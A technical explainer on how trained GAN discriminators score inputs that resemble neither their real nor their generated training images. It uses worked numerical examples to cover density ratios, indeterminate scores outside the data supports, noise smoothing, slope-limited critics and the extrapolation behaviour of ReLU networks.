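# How GAN discriminators judge inputs unlike their real and fake training data

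## What a GAN discriminator is trained to do

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random noise into samples, most often images, that are meant to pass as real. The discriminator takes a real or generated sample and returns a score for how likely it is to be real. The usual goal is a good generator, but the trained discriminator is also tempting to reuse because it has processed many real samples and returns a score for any input.

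The meaning of a discriminator's score depends on the input. A discriminator trained on photographs of house numbers and a generator's imitations of them will still score a black rectangle, which resembles neither. In an appendix to their 2018 work on using discriminators to rate generative models in tournaments, Olsson and colleagues observed that a discriminator has no particular incentive to choose either label for such an input. Training reduces a loss computed on the training examples. No black rectangle was among them, so labeling one real or fake would not have changed the loss.

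### The two networks and their training

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced GANs in 2014 in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, where they compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. The comparison holds up well if the police have only ever handled genuine notes and one gang's counterfeits, because the discriminator is trained only on real data and one generator's output.

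The generator, G, receives a vector z of random numbers from some simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, and outputs a sample G(z). Many random vectors yield many samples, and the distribution of those samples is p_g. The real data have a distribution of their own, p_data, which nobody can write down; there is only a training set drawn from it. The discriminator, D, maps an input x to a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x came from the real data. One value function covers both networks:

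V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E stands for an average, over real samples x in the first term and over noise vectors z in the second. A real sample that scores 0.9 contributes log 0.9, or about −0.11, while one that scores 0.1 contributes about −2.30. For fakes, a score of 0.9 contributes about −2.30 and a score of 0.1 about −0.11. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it. Goodfellow (2016) points out in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* that the discriminator's cost is the standard cross-entropy of a two-class classifier, and that only the source of the examples is unusual, with one batch coming from the dataset, labeled 1, and the other from the generator, labeled 0.

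A round of training in the 2014 procedure runs like this:

1. Draw a batch of noise vectors and run them through the generator to get fakes. Draw an equally large batch of real samples from the training set.
2. Score both batches with the discriminator. Move its parameters a small step in the direction that raises log D(x) on the real samples and log(1 − D(G(z))) on the fakes, on average. Leave the generator alone.
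3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 k times. Goodfellow and colleagues used k = 1, the cheapest option.
4. Draw a new batch of noise vectors. Move the generator's parameters a small step in the direction that lowers log(1 − D(G(z))), and leave the discriminator alone. The gradient for this step passes through the discriminator, so it carries information about how each fake would have to change to score higher.

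Training the discriminator to completion before each generator update would be closer to the theory, but Goodfellow and colleagues ruled it out because it would take too much computation. On a finite dataset, it would also cause overfitting.

In practice, "Generative Adversarial Nets" trains the generator to maximise log D(G(z)) instead of minimising log(1 − D(G(z))). Early in training, the fakes are crude and the discriminator rejects them with high confidence, so log(1 − D(G(z))) is almost flat. For a fake that scores 0.01, the slope of log(1 − D(G(z))) with respect to the discriminator's raw output is only 0.01 in size, while the slope of log D(G(z)) is 0.99. The discriminator's own objective stays the same.

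All the fakes in this loop come from the current version of one generator. As the generator improves, the crude fakes of the early rounds drop out of the batches, and the discriminator keeps updating on the later ones. It never receives images from another generator or labeled images of any other kind.

The same game is still in use. *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) turns a diffusion model, which builds an image from a text prompt in many small denoising steps, into a generator that needs only one step. It alternates the two updates much as above, using the second form of the generator's objective. Its discriminator is more elaborate, built on a frozen, pretrained image encoder, but it is still trained to separate real images from one generator's output.

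### What the score compares

Suppose that the generator stays fixed and that the discriminator can take any value at any input, with no limit from its architecture or its data. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the best discriminator is then

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

The terms p_data(x) and p_g(x) are densities, which measure how concentrated each distribution is around the input x. If an image has density 0.3 under the real distribution and 0.1 under the generator's, then D* = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75, meaning that three in four such images that reach the discriminator are real.

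The formula becomes simpler on another scale. Most discriminators first compute an unbounded number, the logit, and then squash it into the range from 0 to 1. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, log(D / (1 − D)). At the optimum 1 − D* equals p_g(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)), so the sum in the denominator cancels, and what remains is

logit of D*(x) = log(p_data(x) / p_g(x))

This is the logarithm of the density ratio r, which is the input's density under the real distribution divided by its density under the generator's. *Learning in Implicit Generative Models* (2016) relates r to the discriminator's score D by D = r / (r + 1) and r = D / (1 − D). In the example, r is 3 and the logit is about 1.10. All of this assumes that half of the discriminator's inputs are real and half are fake, as in the loop above. With nine real samples to every fake, the same two densities would give a score of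 0.96.

A few more cases show what the ratio keeps and what it throws away.

| Density under real data | Density under generator | D* | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.25 | −1.10 |
| 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.75 | 1.10 |

The top three rows have the same image and the same real data distribution but different generators, and the score falls from 0.75 to 0.25. The image in the last row is a thousand times rarer than the one in the top row under both distributions, yet it gets the same score. A high score therefore means that an image turns up more often among the real samples than among this generator's fakes, not that it is typical of real photographs, sharp, or convincing to a person. If the generator is perfect, p_g equals p_data, and the optimal discriminator gives every photograph and every fake a score of one half.

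Experiments with trained discriminators fit this reading. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) describes freezing a generator and training a new discriminator against it from scratch. The discriminator learned to tell real from fake almost without error. Even when the generator was a DCGAN, an early convolutional image GAN, that had trained for 25 passes through the data and produced remarkably good samples, the discriminator scored those samples near zero.

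Li and colleagues found a different mismatch, between a discriminator's logits and image quality. They compared the average logit of real images minus that of generated images with FID, a standard measure of how far generated images depart from real ones in their overall statistics. In one configuration, the gap between the logits stayed large and almost constant while FID got worse. The gap was also specific to that training run. Their discriminator receives the encoder's features through a random mixing, which in this configuration was drawn once at the start. When they replaced it with a fresh draw and changed nothing else, the gap dropped from about 5.0 to about zero. These are averages over batches from one system, so we can infer little from them about the score of any single image, but they are evidence against using the gap to measure image quality.

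*A Brief Introduction to Generative Models* (2021) concludes that a generator is poor if a discriminator can reliably separate its samples from real ones, including on new samples. If the discriminator fails to do this, the generator may be good or the discriminator may be weak, and the score doesn't show which. Given the DCGAN result, "poor" has to mean a poor match to the real distribution, because a generator with a poor match can still produce images that look fine.

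### Support, and three kinds of unfamiliar input

The formula for D* is defined only where at least one of the two densities is above zero. A distribution's support is the set of inputs it can produce, and for images the support is a small part of the space of possible pixel grids. *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) gives the example of a generator that turns 100 random numbers into a 64 by 64 pixel image. The 100 numbers determine all 4,096 pixels, so the generator's images can hardly fill the space of possible grids. Real photographs are confined too, because the things they show have regular structure.

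Two such thin sets may overlap little or not at all. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the two extremes. If the two distributions are identical, a sample carries no information about its source. If their supports are disjoint, the optimal discriminator can equal one everywhere on the real support and zero everywhere on the generator's. *Lipschitz-Constrained Discriminators in Generative Modeling* (Pinto and Birmpa, 2026) adds that training uses only finite sets of real and generated samples, which generally do not coincide. The black rectangle lies outside both supports, so both densities are zero there and the formula gives 0/0.

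An input unlike a model's training data is usually called out-of-distribution. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines the term as everything outside the set of in-distribution inputs, which is clear enough for a model with one training distribution. But a discriminator has two, and a typical fake lies outside the real distribution even though the discriminator has trained on thousands like it. For a discriminator, the useful definition of "out-of-distribution" is therefore unlike both the real samples and the fakes.

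*Uncertainty-Aware Ankle Exoskeleton Control* (2025) describes a GAN trained on data from a set of known tasks, and says that once the generator imitates those data successfully, the discriminator can classify inputs as in-distribution or out-of-distribution. The theory doesn't support this. If the imitation is perfect, the optimal score is one half on all the familiar data, and nothing in the objective pushes the score for an unknown movement below that. The detector may still work in practice, but the objective wouldn't explain why. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) criticizes detectors built on ordinary classifiers for a related reason, and calls for methods that at least try to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. A discriminator does estimate something of that form, but the only "different distribution" it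 was trained on is its own generator's.

Inputs can be unfamiliar in different ways, and the mildest case is held-out real data, such as photographs of house numbers that come from the same source as the training set but were not used in training. These photographs come from p_data, so the optimal discriminator treats them the same as the training photographs. A trained network that treats the two sets differently has learned something about its particular training images rather than about the distribution. This happened with BigGAN, a large image GAN whose discriminators recognised their training images but did no better than chance on held-out ones, as discussed in the forum thread *GAN Discriminators Don't Generalize?*.

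The optimal discriminator D* may give a high score to images from another generator, even though a user would want them labelled fake. D* compares p_data with the density of one particular generator. If a second generator's images fall where real photographs are common and the first generator rarely produces anything, D* scores them high, which is correct for the training task. The second generator can even be the same network under different conditions. *Tarsier* (2020), a paper on sharpening low-resolution images, searches for noise inputs that make a trained generator produce better pictures. The training noise came from a Gaussian centred on zero, and *Tarsier* warns that the discriminator is inaccurate on images made from noise of extreme size or direction. It therefore uses a deliberately pessimistic version of the realism score.

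The black rectangle, television static and a photograph of a dog are all far from both the real and the generated samples, though how far is a matter of degree. *COOkeD* (2025), which deals with ordinary image classifiers, distinguishes near inputs, which show a new class of object in the familiar visual style, from far inputs, which also differ in style. By that standard, a street photograph of a shop's name is near the house numbers and the rectangle is far from them. A held-out photograph or another generator's fake has a true label, but the rectangle came from neither the street nor the generator, so it has no true label and no score the discriminator gives it can count as an error in the task it learned.

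## Why the training objective does not fix the score far from the data

The formula for D* comes from a calculation that treats each input separately, and the same calculation shows where the objective stops constraining the score. An average over noise vectors is also an average over the samples that the generator makes from them, so Goodfellow and colleagues rewrite the value function as one integral over inputs:

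V(D, G) = ∫ [p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x))] dx

If the discriminator can take any value at any input, changing its score for one image does not affect its scores for the others. Maximizing the bracket at each x therefore maximizes V.

### The optimum at a single input

Pick an input and write a for its density under the real distribution, b for its density under the generator's, and y for its score. The bracket becomes

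a log y + b log(1 − y)

The slope of this expression in y is a/y − b/(1 − y), which is zero when a(1 − y) = by, or y = a/(a + b). The curve bends downward everywhere between 0 and 1, so it peaks only at this y, which is the value of D*.

The position of the peak depends only on the ratio of a to b, but its sharpness depends on their size. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the best score of 0.75 gives −0.225, and a score of 0.5 lowers the value by 0.052 to −0.277. If we divide both densities by a thousand, the best score is still 0.75, but a score of 0.5 lowers the value by only 0.00005. At a = b = 0 the expression is zero for every y, so a score of 0.01 is as good as a score of 0.99. Only training examples at such inputs, for instance background noise used as a third source of data, would give the curve a peak there.

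Goodfellow and colleagues exclude the case a = b = 0 from their proof and end it by noting that the discriminator does not need to be defined outside the two supports. This gap does not affect their result, because they wanted to know which generator is optimal, and a generator's samples always lie in its own support. The gap matters when someone uses the discriminator on its own to score images outside both supports.

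In an appendix to *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou write that what the discriminator does outside the supports of the real and generated distributions is "irrelevant" because the loss doesn't depend on it.

They prove that a perfect discriminator exists if the real and generated images lie on two thin sets that do not line up. The discriminator they construct scores 1 in a narrow region around the real images and 0 everywhere else, so it rejects the black rectangle. But we can also construct one that scores 0 in a narrow region around the generated images and 1 everywhere else, so it accepts the black rectangle. Both discriminators classify every real and generated image correctly, and both reach the highest possible value of V, which is zero.

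The same problem can arise without the logarithms in V. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2019) show in *Lipschitz Generative Adversarial Nets* that for any GAN that puts no restriction on the discriminator, the best score at an input depends only on the two densities at that input. One of their examples is the least-squares GAN, which replaces the logarithms with squared distances to two target values, α for fakes and β for real samples. The best score is then (α p_g(x) + β p_data(x)) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)), which is again 0/0 outside both supports.

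### What a finite training set leaves open

So far we have assumed that the discriminator is trained on the exact distributions. Actual training uses a finite set of real images and a finite number of fakes, and the averages in V run over those images alone. Franceschi, de Bézenac and colleagues (2022), in *A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs*, state as a proposition that two discriminators have equal losses if they agree on every training sample, real and fake, however they differ elsewhere. If the discriminator can take arbitrary values, the training problem therefore has either no best solution or infinitely many, and all the best solutions agree on the training samples.

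The proposition covers the common losses, which include examples of both outcomes. The least-squares loss with targets of 1 and −1 has infinitely many solutions, because it determines the best scores only at the training samples and all other scores can take any value. The original loss usually has no solution, because if a real training image has no exact duplicate among the fakes, raising its logit always improves the loss a little, so no finite logit is the best one.

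This result covers many more inputs than the pointwise proof. The exact distributions fix the score of a held-out photograph of a house number, because that photograph lies in the real support. The finite-sample loss fixes neither that score nor the score of a training photograph with one pixel altered. The same is true of every classifier that learns from a finite sample, and many still do well on new data. But a held-out photograph has a correct score under the exact distributions, so we can check whether the network came close to it. We can't do this for the black rectangle, because the exact distributions don't fix its score either.

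Franceschi and colleagues care about this mainly because the generator learns from the slope of the score at its own fakes. That slope depends on the scores right next to the fakes, which the loss does not constrain. GANs nevertheless train, so something other than the loss must be shaping those scores. The paper therefore includes the discriminator's architecture in its theory, using infinitely wide networks.

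Zhou and colleagues trained least-squares discriminators on simple synthetic data, where these slopes are easy to plot. The slopes at the fakes pointed in what looked like random directions. The pattern was also highly sensitive to the training settings, which they attribute to the undetermined scores outside the two supports. These are toy problems, but the result is what one would expect if the loss does not determine the surrounding scores.

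### Regions with very little probability

An input can lie inside the real support and still be missing from the training set. Suppose that some unusual kind of house-number photograph makes up one millionth of the real distribution. A training set of 50,000 images misses it with probability

(1 − 0.000001)^50,000 ≈ 0.95

A training set would need about three million images to have a 95% chance of including at least one example. Training for longer would not raise this chance, because the discriminator trains on the same 50,000 real images repeatedly.

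The generator, by contrast, makes new fakes for every batch. Suppose that it has stopped changing and also puts one millionth of its samples in this region, so the correct score there is 0.5. Over 200,000 steps with 64 real and 64 generated images each, the discriminator receives 12.8 million fakes, about 13 of them from the region. The training set probably has no real image there, in which case those 13 fakes are the discriminator's only examples from the region. If the training set does have one real image there, the discriminator receives it about 256 times, and real examples outnumber fakes in the region by about 20 to 1. A discriminator that fitted these counts would score the region near 0 in the first case and about 0.95 in the second.

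Even with the exact distributions, the objective would only slightly penalize a wrong score in the region. When the generator is perfect, V is about −1.39, and scoring the region 0.01 instead of the correct 0.5 lowers V by about three millionths.

### If no density is exactly zero

A reasonable objection is that the 0/0 case never arises if the real distribution has positive density everywhere, as the Gaussian and many other familiar distributions do. Shannon (2020), in *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training*, argues that this is true of natural images. They lie close to a thin set but almost never exactly on it, because sensor noise alone makes it hard to call any image impossible. Adding an imperceptible amount of white noise to the data would guarantee positive density everywhere.

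On this view, D* is defined at the black rectangle, but its value there depends on the generator. Most generators can produce only a thin set of images. If the real density is positive everywhere and the generator's is zero almost everywhere, the log of the density ratio is infinite almost everywhere. The optimal discriminator then gives a score of 1 to the black rectangle, television static and nearly every other grid of pixels, and rejects only a thin region around the generator's images. Shannon notes that a powerful enough discriminator can do this without learning anything about natural images.

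Shannon recommends adding noise inside the generator and to its output, so that both densities are positive everywhere. D* is then strictly between 0 and 1 at every input. A one-dimensional example shows how much such a score is worth far from the data. Let the real distribution be a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the generator produce a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The ratio of the two densities gives

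logit of D*(x) = log s + (x²/2)(1/s² − 1)

The table compares a generator whose spread is 10% too wide with one whose spread is 10% too narrow.

| x | Density under real data | D* if s = 1.1 | D* if s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.0000015 | 0.11 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 8 × 10⁻²³ | 0.0002 | 0.99999 |

The two optimal discriminators are almost the same where the data are, and both are close to one half there because both generators are good. At x = 10, the discriminator for the wide generator outputs nearly 0 and the one for the narrow generator outputs nearly 1, and both are correct. The wide generator's density at 10 is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, five thousand times the real density. The narrow generator's density there is about 7 × 10⁻²⁸, so the real density is a hundred thousand times larger. D* depends only on the ratio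 of the real and generated densities, so it can be close to 0 or 1 even when the input is extremely improbable under both distributions.

The logit also grows with the square of the distance, so the optimal score gets closer to 0 or 1 as the input moves farther from the data. Other small errors in the generator produce different patterns. For example, if the generator's standard deviation is exactly 1 but its mean is 0.1, the optimal score is 0.27 at x = 10 and 0.73 at x = −10.

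Training would not find these values anyway. With s = 1.1, replacing the optimal score by 0.5 at every input further than 10 from zero changes V by less than 10⁻¹⁹, which is roughly a trillion times smaller than the rounding error of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The objection is correct that D* can exist everywhere, but its score far from the data is not one that a user could interpret as realism or that training could reach.

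### Adding noise to both distributions

Shannon's remedy changes the generator. Arjovsky and Bottou propose adding noise to the discriminator's inputs, real and generated alike, and they derive the densities that result. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the smoothed real density at x is proportional to the average, over all real images y, of

exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the two images. Each real image becomes a cloud, and the density at x adds up what all the clouds contribute there. The generator's density works the same way.

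The exponential falls so fast that, far from the data, the nearest images dominate each average. Write d_r for the distance from x to the nearest real image and d_g for the distance to the nearest fake. Apart from a correction for how much probability lies around those nearest images,

logit of D*(x) ≈ (d_g² − d_r²) / 2σ²

Suppose there is one real point at 0 and one fake point at 1, and σ is 0.2. The inputs x = 5 and x = −5 are both at least 20 standard deviations from the nearest data point. At x = 5, the distances to the real and fake points are 5 and 4, so the logit is (16 − 25)/0.08 = −112.5, and the discriminator classifies the input as fake with near certainty. At x = −5, the logit is 137.5, and the discriminator classifies the input as real with near certainty.

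The discriminator classifies an input as real or fake according to which support is nearer, however far away both are. An input that lies 1,000 units from the nearest real image and 1,000.1 from the nearest fake gets a logit of about 2,500. The correction for probability hardly matters at this scale, since the logit would drop by only about 7 if the nearest real image carried a thousandth of the real probability.

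The certainty also depends on the shape of the noise. Arjovsky and Bottou also consider noise whose density falls off much more slowly than a Gaussian's, as one over the distance to the power d + 1, where d is the number of dimensions. On a line, this is one over the squared distance. For the same two points, the input at x = 5 then scores (1/25) / (1/25 + 1/16) = 0.39, and an input at x = 100 scores 0.495. The score still favors the nearer point, but it approaches one half as the distance grows, whereas with Gaussian noise and the same data it approached certainty.

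In *Skill Rating for Generative Models* (2018), Olsson and colleagues trained their discriminators on real and generated images with added Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.2). They write in the main text that a discriminator rates a sample by whether it is closer to the real data or to the fakes, however little it resembles either. Their appendix makes the weaker claim that, for such samples, nothing pushes the discriminator toward either label. The two claims are compatible because, with noisy inputs, the exact optimum makes that comparison at every distance, but training barely pushes the discriminator toward the optimum far from the data.

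A house-number image has 32 by 32 pixels in three colors, or 3,072 values, so noise of 0.2 per value moves it by about 0.2 × √3,072 ≈ 11. If the values run from −1 to 1, an all-black image is about 55 from an all-gray one. Noise essentially never moves an image that far, so the noisy training images fall far short of the black image, which remains as unfamiliar as before.

Arjovsky and Bottou warn of a more awkward side effect. Once the discriminator trains on noisy inputs, the generator's clean images have probability zero under its training distribution, so its errors on them don't affect its loss. A generator that trains on the scores of its clean images could then exploit those errors and produce meaningless samples that score well. To prevent this, Arjovsky and Bottou add the noise in the generator's training step too, so that both networks train on the same kind of image.

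### Limiting the slope

The Wasserstein GAN ties distant scores to the data more directly by limiting how fast the score can change between inputs. Its discriminator, called a critic, outputs an unbounded number instead of a probability, and training raises the critic's average score on real images minus its average score on fakes. Without a limit, this gap could grow indefinitely, so the scores of any two inputs may differ by at most the distance between them. A function that meets this limit is called 1-Lipschitz. The largest gap that such a critic can reach equals the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn the generator's distribution into the real one.

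With a real point at 0 and a fake at 1, as before, the critic can score them 0.5 and −0.5, a gap of 1, the most the slope limit allows. It could equally score them 100.5 and 99.5, because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, adding a constant to an optimal critic gives another optimal critic. In their experiments, the critic's scores oscillated during training. We can therefore interpret a raw critic score only by comparing it with the scores of known images.

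With the training scores kept at 0.5 and −0.5, the critic's score at x = 5 is limited by that input's distance from each training point. The input is 5 away from the real point, so its score must be within 5 of 0.5, between −4.5 and 5.5. It is 4 away from the fake, so its score must also be within 4 of −0.5, between −4.5 and 3.5. Both conditions allow any score from −4.5 to 3.5. The critic can output any of these scores without changing either training score, so the choice does not affect the objective.

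| Input x | Lowest permitted score | Highest permitted score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | −4.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | −9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100 | −99.5 | 98.5 |

Between the two training points the critic's score is fixed, because it must change at the maximum slope the whole way to get from one score to the other. Beyond them, the range of allowed scores widens by 2 for every unit of distance, because the rule limits only the change per unit and the score can move in either direction. At x = 5 the critic can score the input anywhere from 4 points below the fake to 3 points above the real example. More training images add conditions that the score must meet, but each condition loosens with distance in the same way. The limit is therefore most useful near the data and weakest far from it, where inputs are hardest to interpret.

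Zhou and colleagues propose a variant that penalizes the critic's steepest slope instead of capping it at 1, and they prove that for a broad class of losses the best critic exists and is unique. In general, this result does not determine the score everywhere. The objective consists of averages over the real and generated images plus that penalty, so it stays the same if we change the critic away from both supports without changing its steepest slope. The score is therefore unique outside the supports only where the slope limit allows a single value, as it does between the two points in the example.

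The objective does fix the score far from the data when the generator is perfect, because the penalty then drives the critic's slope to zero and every input gets the same score. The black rectangle therefore scores the same as a real photograph. An ordinary Wasserstein critic has no such penalty, and Zhou and colleagues note that when the generator is perfect, every function that respects the slope limit is an optimal critic.

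Loosening the limit has the opposite effect. Pinto and Birmpa prove that as a discriminator's maximum slope L grows, its scores approach those of an unrestricted discriminator. They state this convergence only on the supports of the real and fake data, and warn that the limit may not be unique where the supports don't overlap. They also suggest starting training with a small L, while the fakes are still far from the real images, and raising it later. If the scores on the data stay roughly the same, the permitted range of scores at a distant input is proportional to L, so the discriminator would have more freedom on unfamiliar inputs at the end of such training than at the start.

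The slope limit may not apply at these inputs, because the Wasserstein distance doesn't require it there. Zhou and colleagues show that the distance is the same if the limit applies only between real and generated points. In their example, the real points lie on a vertical line and the fakes on a parallel line one unit away. A critic that outputs 1 on the first line and 0 on the second is optimal under this weaker limit, and its value everywhere else is undefined.

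The gradient penalty, a common training method that Zhou and colleagues build on, measures the slope only at random points on the straight lines between real and generated images. In the two-point example, these points all lie between 0 and 1, so the penalty never measures the slope between x = 1 and x = 5, and the range from −4.5 to 3.5 no longer holds. Another method, spectral normalization, limits the slope by rescaling the network's weights. The weights are the same for every input, so this limit does hold far from the data, though the range of possible scores still widens with distance.

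## How the network and its training set the score there

A trained discriminator gives a black rectangle a score even though the loss doesn't depend on that score. It computes every score with the same weights, so when training adjusts them to raise the score of a house-number photograph, the black rectangle's score usually changes too. The size and direction of that change depend on the architecture, the starting weights and the length of training.

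### Corrections that spread from the training images

Take one training step on a single real photograph y. Gradient ascent moves the weights in the direction that raises the logit of y fastest. Write g(y) for that direction, a list with one number per weight. The size of the step is also proportional to 1 − D(y), so a real photograph with a low score causes a larger correction. At any other input x, the step changes the logit in proportion to

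k(x, y) = g(x) · g(y)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. If the same weights affect the logits of x and y in the same way, k is large and x's logit moves with y's. Fakes push the logit down instead, in proportion to D(y).

The function k is the neural tangent kernel. In an ordinary network it changes as the weights change. Franceschi and colleagues study the limit of infinitely wide layers, where k stays constant throughout training and depends only on the architecture and on how the starting weights are distributed. For the original GAN loss, their update equation amounts to

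rate of change of logit(x) = average over real y of k(x, y)(1 − D(y)) − average over fakes y of k(x, y) D(y)

The averages run over training images only, but x can be any input at all. Adding up the changes over a training run gives

logit(x) = starting logit(x) + c₁k(x, x₁) + c₂k(x, x₂) + …

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the training images and training determines the numbers c₁, c₂ and so on. Franceschi and colleagues prove that this solution exists and is unique. The loss would accept any score for the black rectangle, but the starting point, kernel, data and training time together allow only one. In GAN training the starting logit comes from the discriminator of the previous round, so it already contains corrections from earlier fakes.

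The kernel has a simple formula for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, and without bias terms, the constants that most networks add in each layer. Up to a constant factor, k is the product of the two inputs' lengths and a number that depends on the angle between them. That number is 2 for inputs in the same direction, 1/π ≈ 0.32 for inputs at a right angle and 0 for opposite inputs. (An image's length is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values.)

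Suppose the training data are one real point and one fake point, which are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and the starting logit is zero everywhere. By symmetry, the two points get equal and opposite values of c, which are 1 and −1 in the table.

| Direction of the input | Logit at length 1 | Score at length 1 | Score at length 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the real point | 1.68 | 0.84 | above 0.9999999 |
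| Halfway between real and fake | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Same as the fake | −1.68 | 0.16 | below 0.0000001 |
| Opposite to the fake | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Opposite to the real point | −0.32 | 0.42 | 0.04 |

The discriminator has no training data in the direction opposite the fake, but it still scores an input there at 0.96 if the input is long enough. Along any direction, the logit is proportional to the input's length, so only inputs exactly on the boundary between the two labels stay at 0.5.

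Franceschi and colleagues also point out that without bias terms, the kernel between an all-zero input and any other input is zero, so training never changes the all-zero input's score from 0.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this input is the black rectangle. If they run from −1 to 1, it is a plain gray image, and the black rectangle has the largest norm an input can have. The pixel scale can therefore change the score of the same picture.

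Franceschi and colleagues tested how much the kernel matters by moving a cloud of generated points along the slope of a critic's score and measuring how far it ended up from the real points. They used the Sinkhorn divergence, which is close to zero when the two clouds match. On one two-dimensional problem, the final divergence was 3 × 10⁻⁹ with an infinitely wide ReLU critic, 0.07 with the same critic without bias terms, and 0.002 with a Gaussian-shaped kernel, whose value shrinks with distance. The loss and the target were the same each time, so the differences come from how each kernel fills in the scores around the training points.

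A ReLU critic of ordinary width left a divergence of 0.005 on the same problem, more than a million times the infinite-width figure. The theory is an approximation, although the two kinds of critic looked alike in plots for fixed toy data. Its constant kernel rules out feature learning, in which a network develops its own detectors for things such as the strokes of a digit. Franceschi and colleagues also know of no work that extends the theory to spectral normalization, and they have no exact solution for the original GAN loss, only the update equation. In their experiments, they set the starting logit to zero at every step because tracking all the earlier discriminators would have taken too much computation.

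*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) uses a related formula that adds up the kernel's contributions throughout training. According to the paper, inputs outside the training distribution receive "weak or ambiguous corrections." In one experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits classified most printed digits fairly well but did poorly on 6, 7 and 9.

The score also depends on the form in which the network receives the input. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares models that differ only in an initial transformation of the input. Their training losses are indistinguishable, but their predictions diverge outside the training range. In one of the paper's examples, the sine function and its degree-9 Taylor polynomial differ by at most 0.007 between −π and π, but at 2π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 11.9. By the same reasoning,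 a discriminator that works on features from a pretrained image encoder may score a black rectangle very differently from one that works on raw pixels, even if both separate the training images equally well.

### Straight lines beyond the data

A ReLU network divides input space into a finite number of regions, and the logit is a linear function of the pixel values within each one. Training places the boundaries between regions to fit the data. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains that nothing outside the data causes training to add more boundaries, so the outermost regions extend indefinitely and the logit continues the linear trend it had at the edge of the data.

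*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this. Multiplying all the values of almost any input by a growing factor moves the input along a straight line. Because the regions are convex, the line cannot re-enter a region it has left. There are finitely many regions, so the line must eventually stay in one. From then on the logit changes at a constant rate, and unless that rate is zero, the score approaches 0 or 1.

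If a discriminator's logit starts at 0 and rises by 0.5 per unit of distance, the score is 0.92 after 5 units, 0.993 after 10 and 0.99995 after 20. The theorem covers convolutional networks, residual networks and leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. It doesn't determine whether the discriminator will label inputs in a given direction real or fake.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded, so Hein and colleagues measured how much scaling their classifiers needed. They took images of uniform random noise and multiplied each by the smallest factor that gave 99.9% confidence in some class. Over 10,000 trials, the median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles), and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. Most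 of the scaled images had values outside the valid range. When Hein and colleagues clipped those values back into the range, each classifier still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the images. At a factor of 28, clipping leaves about 96% of the values at the maximum, so these images are almost entirely white.

Radial basis function networks, which Hein and colleagues also analyze, can do the opposite. They add up Gaussian bumps centered on the training points. Far from every center the bumps nearly vanish, so the network assigns almost equal probability to each class. For example, if a discriminator's bumps have the form exp(−distance²) and their absolute heights add up to 10, its score is between 0.45 and 0.55 for any input at least 2 units from every center. At 3 units, the score is within about 0.0003 of 0.5.

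In *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN*, Santhanam and Grnarova (2018) illustrate the ReLU-like pattern in two dimensions. They trained an ordinary classifier to separate two Gaussian clouds with variance 1, centered at (3, 3) and (−3, −3). It learned a straight boundary and assigned high probability to regions with no training samples. They conclude that the classifier does not model where the data lie.

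The exact density ratio has the same pattern, as it did for the one-dimensional Gaussians earlier, so this behavior isn't necessarily an error. For these two clouds, the correct logit at a point (x₁, x₂) is 6(x₁ + x₂). The point (10, −8) is about 13 standard deviations from the nearer center, and its correct score is 0.999994.

Their second figure maps the score of a GAN discriminator whose real data came from a mixture of two Gaussians. It also appears to contain high-scoring regions with no real or generated samples. The map shows that a high score is poor evidence that an input resembles the real data. We can't tell from the map alone whether the high scores are mistakes, because the correct score in such a region depends on the generator's density there.

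Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found the same problem in density-ratio estimation. They trained a classifier to separate features of familiar objects in driving scenes from features of artificially inserted objects. Like a GAN discriminator, it used the cross-entropy loss and estimated the ratio of two densities. With the standard loss, it made overconfident predictions on unseen data, particularly where training examples were scarce. A modified loss that accounts for how much evidence supports each label reduced this overconfidence in a one-dimensional test with Gaussian data.

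### Drifting back to a constant guess

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports a pattern that seems to contradict Hein and colleagues. As images or texts became less like the training data, the networks' outputs tended to approach one constant value. This value was often close to the constant output that would give the lowest training loss.

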